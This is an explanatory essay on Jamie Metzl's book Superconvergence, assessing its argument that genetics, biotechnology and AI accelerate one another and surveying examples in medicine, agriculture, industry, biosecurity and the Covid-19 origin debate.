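# Jamie Metzl's Superconvergence: Its Argument on Genetics, Biotechnology and AI, and Its Reception

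## What the book argues and what "superconvergence" means

*Superconvergence* (2024) is a book for general readers by Jamie Metzl, an American writer on technology who previously worked for the National Security Council, the State Department and the Senate Foreign Relations Committee. Metzl argues that advances in genetics, biotechnology and artificial intelligence speed one another up and could together remake medicine, farming and industry, but that institutions are too slow to keep these changes safe. Timber Press published the hardback in June 2024 and a revised and updated paperback in October 2025. The hardback has eight chapters: "The nature of change", "From precision to predictive healthcare", "Hackriculture" (on crops), "Newnimals" (on altered livestock), "Nonimals" (on animal products made without the animal), "It's the bioeconomy, Stupid", "What could go wrong?" and "Castles in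 the air".

Metzl has no scientific training. His graduate degrees are an Oxford doctorate in Southeast Asian history and a law degree, and he told The Creative Penn, a podcast for authors, that he last took a biology course in 11th grade. He taught himself the science from the 1990s on, and in 2019 the World Health Organization appointed him to its expert committee on human genome editing. He also has a commercial interest in the field, because he helped set up an investment fund that holds stakes in about 90 biotechnology companies. On the same podcast, he said that a research assistant had used an early version of ChatGPT to format the hardback's footnotes and that about half came back invented. He said fixing them was painful, but not whether any reached print.

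Genome sequencing and gene editing recur in the book. Sequencing reads the order of the chemical letters in an organism's DNA, about three billion pairs in a human. Gene editing changes DNA at a chosen place. In CRISPR, the most widely used family of editing tools, a guide molecule leads an enzyme to a matching stretch of DNA. The enzyme cuts the DNA, and the cell deletes, inserts or swaps letters when it repairs the break. Newer variants, base editing and prime editing, change letters without cutting both strands.

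AlphaFold, the third tool, is Google DeepMind's AI system for predicting the shape of proteins. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds up, and its function in the body depends heavily on the folded shape. Laboratories used to work out shapes by X-ray crystallography, which Metzl says took about three years per protein. AlphaFold predicts the shape from the sequence of amino acids. On The Jordan Harbinger Show, Metzl multiplied three years by roughly 215 million known proteins and credited the program with saving 645 million years of research time. The figure only conveys scale, because it uses the slowest case for every protein and assumes that somebody would have studied all of them.

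### Convergence in the strict sense

Superconvergence means that several technologies, chiefly genetics, biotechnology and AI, advance together because an improvement in one brings forward the next improvement in the others. The publisher's description of *Superconvergence* says these technologies are "catalyzing each other in radical and accelerating ways". Technologies can also advance at the same time without speeding each other up. Batteries and vaccines have both improved a great deal since the 1990s, but vaccines would have improved at much the same pace if battery research had stopped.

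Metzl speaks more loosely. In an interview on The James Altucher Show, *Superconvergence* (2024), he said that there is "just one technology", since nobody could have built a microphone without agriculture and the civilizations it made possible. That dependence is real but runs one way, because microphones don't improve the wheat harvest. In the Infosys Knowledge Institute's *Jamie Metzl's Superconvergence* (2025), he said that the same set of factors is accelerating all these fields, which describes a common cause. Neither relation produces compounding growth, which requires a loop in which a field's output comes back to it as something it can use.

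Such a loop exists in biology. Cheap sequencing produces very large numbers of genomes, which AI programs search for patterns, such as a link between a genetic variant and a disease. Such a link is only a correlation, so researchers use CRISPR to introduce the variant into living cells and see whether the cells behave as the program predicted. They then use the results, including failures, to train the next program. The Wellcome Sanger Institute (2024), a British genomics centre, describes working parts of this loop. One of its laboratories uses AI to predict the changes a CRISPR cut will leave in DNA, and has used machine learning to assess how often prime editors succeed. The company Profluent has gone further and used AI to design OpenCRISPR-1, an editing protein that does not exist in nature and that may, on early evidence, edit more specifically.

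Metzl usually tells a grander version, in which computing led to machine learning, which lets scientists study natural designs such as the way a leaf distributes nutrients. Those designs inspire better chips, and the chips speed up everything else. He repeats this in Fast Company Middle East's *A futurist explains 3 essential things* but names no chip developed this way. The omission matters because the leaf example is meant to show that biology speeds up AI, which is much less clear than that AI speeds up biology. Storing data in DNA would be another way for biology to help AI, but Metzl concedes, in the second part of his talk with The Jordan Harbinger Show, that it does not yet beat silicon.

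Metzl compares AI with electricity. When people tell him that they "did AI" because they opened ChatGPT, he asks whether they did electricity today. They cannot say, because electricity had a part in their clothes, their breakfast and their haircut. He argues that AI will likewise become an ingredient of nearly every activity instead of a product on its own. He had already made the point in a column for The Japan Times (2023), with written language and computing as further examples. Economists call such things general-purpose technologies, and the comparison is sound as a claim about reach. It fits less well with his expectation, in Hachette Book Group's *Q&A with Superconvergence author Jamie Metzl*, that AI will eventually learn and grow on its own, like a child whose parents cannot fully control it, since electricity does neither.

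### Four premises

The book's case rests on four premises, which Metzl does not number but which can be put as follows:

1. Innovation accelerates, because more people, better educated and better connected, are working with stronger tools.
2. The power to engineer life and intelligence grows exponentially, understanding of its consequences grows linearly, and the capacity to govern it barely grows at all.
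3. Humans have always altered living things, so a general reluctance to interfere with nature is misplaced.
4. Human tools will in time exceed the complexity of biology.

To support the first point, Metzl notes that the Bronze Age began thousands of years apart in different civilizations, and that a people could add nothing to the world's knowledge of bronze until the recipe reached them. Today a discovery spreads overnight. According to Shortform's *1-Page Book Summary of Superconvergence*, the book compares the refining of copper to AlphaFold because each gave later inventors a new starting point. Metzl adds that there are four times as many people as a century ago and that literacy has risen from 15% to 85%.

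Multiplied together, those two figures mean about 23 times as many literate people, which is a serious reason to expect more invention. But that number can grow by only another half at most, because literacy cannot pass 100% and Metzl expects the population to go from eight billion to ten. If innovation is to keep accelerating, nearly all of the further gains will have to come from better tools, so the premise depends on whether AI can provide them.

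Harbinger cites the book as saying that the next 14 years will bring more progress than the past hundred, and the seven years after that another century's worth. For the second stretch to take half as long as the first, the rate of progress must double about every ten years. Over a century, that would produce well over ten thousand years of progress at the starting rate, the same order of magnitude as the 20,000 years that Harbinger also quotes. The figures are consistent with each other, but nobody has said what a year of progress consists of.

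### Cheaper genomes and new treatments

The price of sequencing is measurable, and it is one of Metzl's favourite examples. Metzl (2024), in *Select quotes from Superconvergence*, gives $2.7 billion for the first human genome in 2003, $4,000 in 2015 and as little as $100 by the time the hardback came out, a 27-million-fold fall. The starting figure exaggerates the fall because it is roughly the bill for the whole Human Genome Project, which took 13 years and had to develop many of its methods as it went. A second genome would have cost less.

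Even so, the figures allow a rough measure of speed. The number of halvings is the base-2 logarithm of the ratio between the first price and the last:

log₂(2,700,000,000 ÷ 100) ≈ 24.7

That is one halving about every ten months for two decades, faster than the two-year doubling usually quoted for computer chips. But on Metzl's own numbers, the fall has slowed. About nineteen of the halvings came before 2015, one every seven or eight months. The drop from $4,000 to $100 is a little over five halvings in nine years, or one every 20 months. The inflated starting figure exaggerates the early pace, but even if a second genome in 2003 had cost only a hundredth as much, the early halvings would have come about every 11 months.

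The price of sequencing has halved some two dozen times, but the number of cures has not grown to anything like the same extent. Metzl told Altucher that doctors can so far use gene therapy against single-gene disorders only in "a very, very limited number of cases". His remark is not a count. New treatments also take years to develop, so some of the benefit of cheaper sequencing may still be to come.

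The most likely explanation is that sequencing was never the slow step. In *Arc Institute's Patrick Hsu on Building an App Store for Biology*, the venture capital firm Sequoia Capital reports the biologist's view that trials and testing hold up new medicines, rather than drug discovery. Asimov Press' *Levers for Biological Progress* quotes a longer list from Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic: scarce data, the speed of the physical world, the intrinsic complexity of organisms and, later on, the human constraints around clinical trials. Cells take time to divide, and a trial that measures five-year survival takes five years. Metzl allows for this when he tells Harbinger that not everything will advance at the same rate and that the acceleration applies to whatever people can digitize or connect to such tools. This qualification considerably weakens the first premise, since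 much of medicine falls outside that category.

The second premise's wording about exponential, linear and glacial growth appears in the publisher's description. In *Can AI Foster a Global Consciousness?*, Metzl says more simply that the ability to cause harm on a planetary scale has grown exponentially and the means of managing it have not. Only the exponential curve has ever had numbers attached, and the sequencing figures show that even there "power" covers both how cheap a tool is and what anyone can accomplish with it. If what people can accomplish grows slowly, institutions have more time than the publisher's wording suggests.

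Metzl could make a strong reply, though. Trials and regulators slow down people who want to cure a disease, but not someone who wants to release a pathogen. If cheap tools reach careless or hostile users at the pace of the first curve while cures arrive at the pace of clinical trials, then the gap that worries him is real, and it is widest where governance has the least control.

### Old breeding and new editing

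Metzl's third and most combative premise is that people can only choose between different ways of manipulating nature, because an untouched state is no longer available. He writes in the hardback that all agriculture is "radical biotechnology", whether the farmer grows quinoa from ancestral seed in Peru or edits genes in a laboratory. He made the same point to Harbinger, saying that people can enjoy hiking in the canyons near Los Angeles because earlier humans removed most of the predators.

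This argument works against the belief that food is good because it is natural. It is weaker against someone who accepts breeding but worries about editing, because the two differ in speed and reach. A breeder selects among variants that turn up in a species and its near relatives and waits a generation to see each result, while gene editing can make a chosen change in a single generation. Older genetic modification had already moved genes between species. Metzl describes goats with spider-silk proteins in their milk, which crossbreeding could not have produced. When Hachette Book Group asked him whether the new tools merely accelerate breeding, he distinguished breeding, gene transfer and editing, then argued mainly that a warmer and more crowded planet will need all the help it can get. That may well be right, but it is a separate argument from the comparison with breeding.

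Some of the differences between breeding and gene editing favor editing. A cross shuffles thousands of genes at once, while an edit may alter only a few letters of DNA. Breeding is slower, but it can still do harm. Metzl says the average American broiler chicken is five times the size of its 1950s ancestors, and that most now hobble on legs that barely support them. Ten thousand years of breeding cannot settle whether a particular edit is justified, and Metzl does not appeal to that history when he condemns the Chinese scientist He Jiankui, who announced the first babies with edited genomes in 2018. He objects that the embryos faced a large risk for a slight and uncertain benefit.

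### Whether tools can outgrow biology

The fourth premise is the most speculative. Metzl told Altucher that medicine will "move up the complexity scale", from the few disorders caused by a single faulty gene, such as sickle cell disease, to conditions involving many genes. The reasoning is that the human body's complexity changes only at the pace of evolution, while tools improve every year, so the tools should eventually catch up. AlphaFold is the best precedent, because biologists had been unable to solve protein folding for decades. Metzl also points out that scientists can take apart finished designs found in nature. He says Carl Benz would have had an easier time inventing the car with a Porsche parked in his workshop.

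But AlphaFold could learn from a large stock of protein shapes that laboratories had already measured, and Metzl himself says that a solvable problem needs this sort of data set. No comparable collection exists for most of what goes on inside a living body. Humans also have around 20,000 protein-coding genes, which makes some 200 million possible pairs and more than a trillion possible triples, far too many to test one by one. Even cells with far fewer genes are not fully understood. In 2016 the J. Craig Venter Institute announced a bacterium with a synthetic genome cut down to the genes it needed to survive, and the institute's scientists still did not know what up to a quarter of those genes did. The institute adds that AI predictions of protein structure have since helped with such questions, so the example shows how much was left to learn but doesn't set a permanent limit.

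The book may be more modest here than its author is in conversation. SoBrief's *Superconvergence*, a machine-made summary, attributes to Metzl a quotation that calls present bioengineering "tinkering at the edges of life" and places building life from scratch far beyond current capacity. That weaker claim is easier to defend and is enough to support most of the book. Farmers bred wheat for thousands of years without knowing what a gene was, and scientists developed the first CRISPR treatment for sickle cell disease without fully understanding the human cell.

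## The promised benefits in medicine, farming, food and industry

Metzl expects medicine to pass through three stages. Most care today belongs to the first, in which doctors treat patients according to population averages. If a trial shows that a drug helps more people than it harms, doctors prescribe it to nearly everyone with the diagnosis, including people it won't help. The second stage, precision medicine, fits the treatment to the patient's own biology, for instance by checking a gene that affects how fast the liver breaks a drug down. The third, predictive medicine, uses genetic and other data to find and treat disease risk before symptoms appear. In *A futurist explains 3 essential things needed to prepare*, Metzl also hopes that people will live in the upper range of what their biology allows and in some areas move beyond it.

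AI matters more at each stage. Comparing the averages of two groups of patients takes only ordinary statistics. Precision medicine often means finding one harmful variant among the four or five million places where a person's genome differs from the reference sequence, and programs can narrow the candidates. Prediction depends most on AI, because it combines thousands of weak signals that are nearly useless alone into an estimate of what will happen years later.

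### Victoria Gray and the sickle cell treatment

Metzl's example of precision medicine is Victoria Gray, a Mississippi woman with sickle cell disease. A single changed letter in her haemoglobin gene made her red blood cells stiff and curved, so they blocked small vessels and caused severe pain. In 2019 she became the first American with the disease to receive CRISPR-edited cells.

The treatment, which Vertex Pharmaceuticals now sells as Casgevy, works without correcting the faulty letter. Before birth, people make a form of haemoglobin that the mutation does not affect. The body switches to the adult form after birth, as Goodwin's *FDA expands indication for Vertex’s Casgevy to children* (2026) explains, and the edit largely reverses that switch. Technicians collect the patient's blood stem cells and edit them in a laboratory. Doctors then clear the bone marrow with chemotherapy and return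 the edited cells. Of 45 trial patients, 44 had gone without a pain crisis for 35 months on average, according to 2025 figures from the Thalassaemia International Federation.

AI had no real part in this. In 2007 and 2008, researchers found the gene behind the switch by comparing the DNA of people with high and low levels of fetal haemoglobin. Gray's recovery is therefore good evidence that genetics and gene editing help each other, but no evidence for the AI part of Metzl's thesis.

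Few patients have followed her. BioSpace's *Sickle Cell Gene Therapies Casgevy and Lyfgenia Still Lacking Traction* reports 64 infusions of Casgevy in 2025, including some for beta thalassaemia, a related blood disorder. About 100,000 Americans have sickle cell disease. Casgevy's US list price is $2.2 million, and BioPharma Dive reports that the risk of infertility from the chemotherapy has deterred some patients.

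Demand picked up in 2026. Wilder (2026), in *Vertex Pharmaceuticals Q3 Earnings Call Highlights*, reports third-quarter sales of $99 million, up 30% from the previous quarter, and more than 750 patients who have started treatment since launch. He also reports about 200 infusions for the quarter, but $99 million would pay for only 45 at the US list price. The 200 is probably the total since launch, in which case most of these patients are still waiting for their edited cells. In July, US regulators extended their approval to children aged two and over. In November, British regulators extended theirs to children aged five to eleven, and Pinching (2026), in *Vertex wins MHRA backing for wider Casgevy use*, reports that the National Health Service in England will pay for the treatment.

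The science has worked, and the remaining obstacles are the price and the grueling procedure. Editing cells inside the body would avoid the chemotherapy. In 2025 doctors in Philadelphia treated a baby, KJ Muldoon, this way for a rare liver disease, using a base editor that researchers had built for his mutation in about six months. Blood stem cells are harder to reach than the liver, so sickle cell patients will have to wait longer for a similar treatment.

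### Vaccines and drugs

KJ's doctors delivered the editor as messenger RNA (mRNA) in tiny fat droplets, much like the Covid-19 vaccines. mRNA is the working copy of a gene that a cell reads to make a protein. The Covid-19 vaccines carry the instructions for the virus's spike protein, which the body makes and learns to attack. Moderna settled on its vaccine design within two days of seeing the viral genome in January 2020. It could do so because laboratories had spent years learning how to hold such proteins in a stable shape. AI contributed little. Testing and authorization took another 11 months.

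According to Shortform, the book also describes personalized cancer vaccines, in which AI plays a larger part. A laboratory sequences the patient's tumour, and an algorithm predicts which of its mutated proteins the immune system will recognize. The manufacturer then encodes up to 34 of them in one strand of mRNA. In a trial with 157 melanoma patients, adding such a vaccine from Moderna and Merck to standard immunotherapy cut the risk of recurrence or death by nearly half. Politics has since become an obstacle to mRNA. In August 2025 the US health department cancelled 22 mRNA vaccine projects worth nearly $500 million. Many scientists rejected the department's argument that the vaccines protect poorly against respiratory infections.

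AlphaFold helps with an early step in making a drug. Most drugs work by fitting into a pocket on a protein, and chemists can look for a molecule that fits once they know the protein's shape. They cannot tell from the shape whether blocking the protein will cure anybody, or whether the molecule will poison the liver.

The most encouraging human evidence for an AI-designed drug comes from Insilico Medicine, which used AI to choose a target protein and design a molecule, rentosertib, against it. In a 2025 trial of 71 patients with a lung-scarring disease, those on the highest dose gained 98 millilitres of lung capacity in 12 weeks, while those on placebo lost 20. Only 18 people took that dose, so a larger trial could easily give a different result. Drug companies are still enthusiastic. Pfizer's chief executive told investors that AI would bring "substantial acceleration" of its research, BioSpace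 reported in September, but such promises to shareholders come without trial results.

Progress at the design stage is much easier to demonstrate. In August 2026 Anthropic reported that its model Claude had successfully designed binders, small proteins that latch onto a chosen target, for 14 of 15 targets. Of 1,320 designs, 354 bound (Enterprise DNA, 2026). The success rate was 22% to 35%, depending on the set-up, compared with the usual 10% to 15%. Two outside firms made and tested the proteins, a step that still takes weeks, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude designed working protein binders*. Claude is a general-purpose model and was running existing design software, so a laboratory without specialists may soon be able to do the same, though a binder is only a starting point for a drug.

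### Claude's search for new enzymes

Researchers have also begun to use AI to look for new biological tools. Fierce Biotech's *Nobel Laureate Jennifer Doudna enters AI protein design arena* reports that Doudna, a biochemist who shared a Nobel Prize for CRISPR, has led a team that used AI to design a compact DNA-cutting enzyme unlike any known in nature. In September 2026 Anthropic announced that about 950 copies of Claude, working as agents, had spent 21 hours searching a vast collection of DNA for unusual reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. The agents gathered more than 200,000 of these enzymes, picked 3,500 candidates and wrote reports on 20 of them.

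One family, which Anthropic calls ART, comes from viruses that infect bacteria. A long row of evenly spaced repeats, each about 200 letters long, sits beside the enzyme's gene. The layout resembles the part of CRISPR that stores its guide sequences. Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues explain in *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays* that ordinary software would have missed this pattern because it sorts sequences by features chosen in advance. A human expert might spot the pattern but cannot read billions of sequences.

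Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system* (2026) describes the human share as "only high-level direction". Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who recently completed a doctorate at the University of Copenhagen, disputes this. His unpublished work, which he had kept on a private Claude account, describes what he calls "essentially the same finding". Recul's *Claude found a viral DNA pattern; who found it first?* (2026) reports that he does not accuse Anthropic of deliberately taking his work, but suspects that the search relied on more prior knowledge and human guidance than Anthropic describes. The session transcripts support Anthropic's account by showing that Claude noticed the repeats while reading the raw DNA, but they do not establish what led it to look there. Outsiders cannot yet compare the two findings in detail.

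Nobody knows what ART does. Laboratory tests showed that the repeats turn into separate short RNA molecules during an infection, so the virus probably uses them, but nobody has edited a gene with the system. Scientists first noticed CRISPR's repeats in 1987 and turned CRISPR into an editing tool only in 2012. AI may well shorten that process, but so far it has sped up only the first step, finding the repeats.

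### Predicting disease

Predictive medicine needs databases that link people's genomes to their later health. UK Biobank, which Metzl mentions to The Creative Penn, holds genomes, blood samples and health records from about half a million British volunteers. In 2025 researchers used the records of 400,000 of them to train Delphi-2M, an AI model that forecasts a person's risk of more than a thousand diseases. It also worked on 1.9 million Danish records, though less accurately. The volunteers were 40 to 69 when they joined, mostly white and healthier than average, so forecasts for people unlike them are less reliable.

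Now that sequencing is cheap, the harder part is picking out the few genetic differences that matter, as Gladstone Institutes' *How AI Is Accelerating Life-Saving Discovery* explains. In 2023 Google DeepMind released AlphaMissense, a program built on AlphaFold. It covers the 71 million possible single-letter changes that swap one amino acid for another, and rates 89% of them as either likely harmful or likely harmless. Clinical geneticists use such ratings cautiously. Under the guidelines that most US laboratories follow, a program's prediction is one piece of evidence, alongside family history, laboratory tests and how common the variant is. Later revisions give the best programs more weight, but a prediction alone still cannot establish that a variant causes disease. This caution is sensible because a wrong call can lead a healthy woman to have her breasts or ovaries removed.

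Metzl wants far more data than a genome and a yearly check-up provide. In his account of predictive care, sensors in homes and personal devices constantly gather health data so that software can detect a change before the patient does. He calls this "an authoritarian's dream", but defends it on the grounds that doctors can often treat a disease more gently and successfully if they catch it sooner.

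That defence is weaker than it looks, because monitoring people for rare diseases produces many false alarms. Suppose one person in 1,000 is developing a disease, and a monitoring system catches 90% of cases but wrongly flags 1% of healthy people. Among 100,000 people, it will find 90 cases and raise about 1,000 false alarms, so only about one alarm in 12 is correct. Even a correct alarm may not help. When South Koreans began having their thyroids scanned routinely, diagnoses of thyroid cancer rose about fifteenfold, but deaths hardly changed. Doctors had mostly found small tumours that would never have harmed anyone, and most of those patients had surgery.

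David Shaywitz, a physician who reviewed the book, objects that the trade will be hard to sell. The history of the DNA-testing company 23andMe supports him. Hackers took data on 6.9 million of its customers in 2023, and when it went bankrupt in 2025, its main asset for sale was its genetic database. About 1.9 million people asked it to delete their data. But UK Biobank recruited half a million volunteers, and many millions of people wear watches that track their heartbeat. People evidently will share health data when they have chosen the purpose and trust the institution. Constant monitoring by an insurer, an employer or a government meets neither condition, and Metzl's defence does not solve this problem.

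### Land, crops and livestock

Metzl told The Creative Penn that if farming stays as it is and ten billion richer people want to eat as Westerners do now, "we're going to have to wipe out all the wild spaces on Earth". He argues that biotechnology can raise yields with less land, water, fertilizer and pesticide.

The argument is right about the danger, but farming has already become much more productive, with world cereal production more than tripling since 1961 on only slightly more land. The World Resources Institute estimated in 2018 that, even if yields kept rising at past rates, feeding the world in 2050 would take nearly 600 million more hectares of farmland, almost twice the area of India. Clearing that much would be a disaster for wildlife, though it is far less than all the remaining wild land. Eating less meat would also save a great deal of land with no new technology, because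 livestock and their feed take up more than three-quarters of farmland and supply less than a fifth of the world's calories.

Gene-edited crops are already on sale, including a tomato sold in Japan since 2021 that was edited to contain more GABA, a compound that may lower blood pressure. England opened a simpler route to market for edited plants in November 2025, and European Union negotiators agreed on similar rules a month later. AI can help breeders guess which genes to change, but it wasn't needed to make the tomato, and plants still take a season to grow. Opposition can also hold back a crop that works. In 2021 the Philippines approved Golden Rice, which had been enriched with a source of vitamin A through older genetic modification, but a court halted its cultivation in 2024.

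The Enviropig shows the same problem in livestock. Pigs cannot digest most of the phosphorus in grain, so it ends up in their manure and washes into rivers, where it feeds algae. In 1999 scientists at the University of Guelph in Canada produced pigs with an added gene for a salivary enzyme that releases the phosphorus. The pigs polluted much less, but no regulator approved them as food, shoppers were wary, and farmers could get much of the benefit by mixing the enzyme into ordinary feed. The pork producers' group that paid for the work withdrew in 2012, and the university killed the herd.

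Regulators have since become more willing to approve genetically altered farm animals. In April 2025 the US Food and Drug Administration approved pigs edited to resist PRRS, a virus that costs American farmers hundreds of millions of dollars a year. The edit removes part of a protein that the virus needs to enter the pig's cells. These pigs may fare better than the Enviropig because farmers themselves gain from a healthy herd, whereas the Enviropig's benefit, cleaner rivers, went mostly to other people. But approval does not guarantee commercial success. AquaBounty won approval for a fast-growing salmon in 2015, after two decades of trying, and stopped farming fish in 2024 because it was short of money. AI played almost no part in developing any of these animals.

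### Animal products without animals

Cultivated meat is meat grown from animal cells without raising and slaughtering an animal. Producers feed the cells a broth of sugars, amino acids and growth factors in a steel tank. Anything more structured than mince also needs a scaffold for the cells. The first cultivated burger, in 2013, cost about $325,000. US regulators allowed two companies to sell cultivated chicken in June 2023, but it has rarely been available outside a few restaurants and shops.

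Italy passed a ban on cultivated meat in 2023, and by the end of 2025 seven US states had banned or suspended sales, beginning with Florida and Alabama in May 2024. Investment fell from more than $1 billion in 2021 to about $140 million in 2024, but most of the fall came before any state had acted. Cost is a bigger obstacle than the bans, which will matter more if the price comes down. Animal cells grow slowly, need expensive nutrients and die if bacteria get into the tank, whereas a chicken can fight off infection and eats cheap feed such as corn. AI can help to find cheaper nutrient mixtures, but it does not make the tanks any cheaper.

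Microbes have done much better than animal cells. Cheese-makers used to get rennet, which curdles milk, from calves' stomachs. Since 1990 they have been able to buy its main enzyme from genetically modified microbes, and most cheese made in the United States now contains it. Drug companies have made human insulin in a similar way since 1982. These are the clearest successes of the bioeconomy, the part of the economy that makes goods with living cells or biological materials. They succeeded because a small amount of protein is valuable and because they don't require people to accept an unfamiliar kind of meat. Both also came decades before the AI that Metzl expects to drive later successes.

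### Spider silk and DNA storage

Metzl's favourite industrial material is spider silk. Spiders eat one another, so people cannot farm them like silkworms, and companies have instead put spider silk genes into bacteria, silkworms and goats. Metzl calls the silk stronger than Kevlar, but Kevlar withstands a greater pull. Silk is tougher, meaning it absorbs more energy before it breaks. The protein has proved easier to make than to spin, because a spider changes the acidity and salt content of the liquid protein as it draws out the thread. AI may help by designing proteins that are easier to spin, but spider silk has remained a niche product.

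DNA can also store data. A program turns the ones and zeros of a file into the four letters of DNA, two bits to a letter, and a machine builds strands with that sequence. To recover the file, a technician sequences the strands and a program corrects the errors. Metzl says magnetic tape lasts 30 to 50 years and DNA could last up to five million in the right conditions. The oldest DNA scientists have read is about two million years old and came in tiny fragments from frozen ground in Greenland, but even a few thousand years would be enough for an archive.

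The main obstacle is the cost of writing data into DNA. In a 2017 experiment, researchers paid about $7,000 to write two megabytes, less than many photographs take up. Writing has become cheaper since, but the steep fall in sequencing costs helps only with reading the data back. AI slightly improves error correction but does little for the chemistry that builds each strand letter by letter.

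## The dangers the book names and the global body it proposes

The tools behind these benefits can also cause harm that no single country can contain. According to Shortform, *Superconvergence* focuses on the dangers of engineered pathogens, gene drives and changes to the human genome. Metzl's general remedy is better governance, by which he means everything that governments, companies and citizens do to steer a technology.

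### Pathogens and laboratory accidents

A pathogen can escape when a laboratory worker catches it without noticing and goes home. SARS escaped this way from a Beijing laboratory in 2004 and killed one person, as Metzl recounts in *Origins of SARS-CoV-2* (2020). Health officials contained it, partly because people with SARS are most infectious once they are visibly ill. A virus that spreads before symptoms appear would be much harder to stop. In gain-of-function research, scientists make some viruses more transmissible or more virulent, often to learn which natural strains are dangerous. If such a virus escaped, it could cause a worse outbreak than the one they hoped to prevent.

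Cheap DNA synthesis and AI could reduce the skill needed for a biological attack. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) expects a "ChatGPT moment" in biotechnology that many elected officials barely anticipate. In 2025, researchers at the Arc Institute and Stanford University used AI to write complete genomes for viruses that infect bacteria, and 16 of the genomes worked. The team had excluded viruses that infect humans from the training data. An attacker would still need a laboratory and a good deal of practical knowledge. The Biological Weapons Convention bans biological weapons, but *The essentially contested governance of synthetic biology* points out that the convention has no mechanism for checking whether countries comply.

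### Gene drives

A gene drive is a genetic change designed to spread through a wild population faster than normal inheritance allows. An animal normally passes each of its two copies of a gene to about half of its offspring. A CRISPR gene drive cuts the matching chromosome in the cells that make eggs or sperm, and the cell repairs the cut by copying the drive into the gap. Nearly all the offspring then inherit the drive.

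Suppose that a share p of the gene copies in a population carry the drive, that the animals mate at random, and that the drive always copies itself and does its carriers no harm. The share without it then squares in every generation:

1 − p′ = (1 − p)²

A gene drive that starts at 1% passes 99% in nine generations, which for mosquitoes takes less than a year. An ordinary gene that brings no advantage would stay at about 1%. Nine generations is the fastest case, because real drives copy themselves less reliably and animals can evolve resistance. But in 2018 researchers at Imperial College London wiped out caged populations of malaria mosquitoes within about a dozen generations, using a drive that makes females sterile.

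Malaria kills about 600,000 people a year, so a gene drive against the mosquitoes that spread it could be enormously beneficial. Metzl warns that people could also "inadvertently crash ecosystems". That seems less likely with the main African malaria mosquito than with a mammal, since no known predator depends on the mosquito. New Zealand, for example, wants to eradicate its possums, but a drive that reached Australia would threaten them where they are native and protected. One country's decision could change another country's wildlife, and nobody has a proven way to recall a drive that has spread.

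### Heritable genome editing

Heritable genome editing changes eggs, sperm or embryos so that the change passes to later generations. He Jiankui edited embryos that became twin girls, disabling CCR5, a gene whose protein HIV uses to enter cells. Metzl told The Creative Penn that he had predicted the birth of such babies and even which gene would be edited. The father had HIV, but clinics can already prevent transmission by washing the sperm, so the girls gained almost nothing. Their edits did not match the natural mutation known to protect people from HIV, and may have missed some of their cells. People who lack the protein are also more likely to fall seriously ill from West Nile virus.

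Shortform describes two further dangers to society. If only rich parents can afford editing, their children could inherit biological advantages as well as wealth. And if many parents remove the same variants, the population may lose useful ones. A single copy of the sickle cell variant, for instance, protects against malaria. Both dangers are remote for now, because there are so few edited children and most traits depend on thousands of variants.

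The World Health Organization (WHO) set up the committee on which Metzl served in response to the He case. In 2021 the committee recommended an international registry of gene-editing research and a confidential way to report unethical work. It had no power to enforce either, and a Chinese court, not an international body, sent He to prison for three years. Researchers can also move to another country. The Living Library's *Global citizen deliberation on genome editing* warns of "ethics dumping", in which people who want to "perfect" humans look for countries with little capacity to regulate them. The risk has become less theoretical since 2025, when the American start-up Preventive raised about $30 million to study embryo editing, which US law effectively keeps out of clinical trials.

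### The origin of Covid-19

Covid-19 is central to the book because Metzl believes the pandemic began with a research accident in Wuhan and that the Chinese government's cover-up proves governance failed. In *Origins of SARS-CoV-2* he puts the chance of an accidental leak at 85%, though he calls the leak "only a hypothesis". He notes that the Wuhan Institute of Virology collected and altered bat coronaviruses, including one from a cave more than 1,000 miles away, and that nobody has found the animal that brought the virus to the city. Ebright (2024), a molecular biologist, told the US Senate that Wuhan's laboratories held the world's largest collection of bat viruses related to SARS.

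The virus also has a furin cleavage site, a short stretch of its spike protein that helps it infect human cells. Metzl's *The Time Has Come for a Full Accounting of COVID-19 Origins* stresses that no other virus in its immediate family is known to have one. But his hypothesis does not require genetic engineering, since a researcher could have caught a natural virus. He says that finding a wild virus that has the same site and is about 99.9% identical to SARS-CoV-2 would be strong evidence against his hypothesis.

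Supporters of an animal origin point to the Huanan market, one of a few in Wuhan that sold live wild mammals, where many of the first known patients worked or shopped. They have to explain the coincidence of an outbreak in the city with the leading bat coronavirus laboratory, while supporters of a laboratory origin have to explain an early cluster at a market selling animals that could have carried the virus.

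The fullest official review is the World Health Organization's *Independent assessment of the origins of SARS-CoV-2* (2025), by an advisory group of outside experts. They conclude that the best supported hypothesis is that the virus reached people from bats, either directly or through another animal. They cannot say whether it first infected people at the market, and the closest known bat viruses are too different to be its direct source. They found no scientific evidence favouring deliberate manipulation over natural evolution. They can neither confirm nor rule out a laboratory accident, because China has not shared staff health records or laboratory safety documents. *WHO Scientific advisory group issues report on origins of COVID-19* (2025) adds that China has withheld hundreds of early viral sequences and details of the animals on sale.

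The experts had many published studies of animals to weigh but almost no laboratory records, so new documents could change their ranking. Metzl says that a government that blocks an investigation loses the benefit of the doubt. But the missing records are not evidence of a leak, because China also had reason to hide an animal origin, having let the live wildlife trade continue after SARS. In an April 2025 white paper, China blamed frozen goods from abroad, without offering the WHO's experts any new evidence.

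The origin of COVID-19 remains unsettled. In February 2026, 23 of the group's 27 original members restated their conclusion in *Nature*, in a comment that the University of Nebraska Medical Center's *COVID's origins* reproduces in part. In 2023 the US National Intelligence Council and four intelligence agencies leaned towards an animal origin, while the FBI and the Department of Energy leaned towards a laboratory origin. The CIA also came to favour a laboratory origin in January 2025, with low confidence.

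In June 2026 Tulsi Gabbard, then the US director of national intelligence, released files under the headline *Fauci Funded Wuhan Lab Research That Sparked COVID*. DiResta (2026), in *Tulsi Gabbard's Fauci Files Don't Prove What She Says They Prove*, found that the files identify no US-funded virus that became SARS-CoV-2. She considers both a lab origin and a natural one plausible. Some virologists object even to treating both as plausible, and in the University of Sydney's *COVID conspiracies are threatening efforts to prepare for the next pandemic* (2025) they complain of "false balance" in the coverage. Metzl's 85% estimate remains a personal judgement, and it conflicts with the expert group's reading of the published science.

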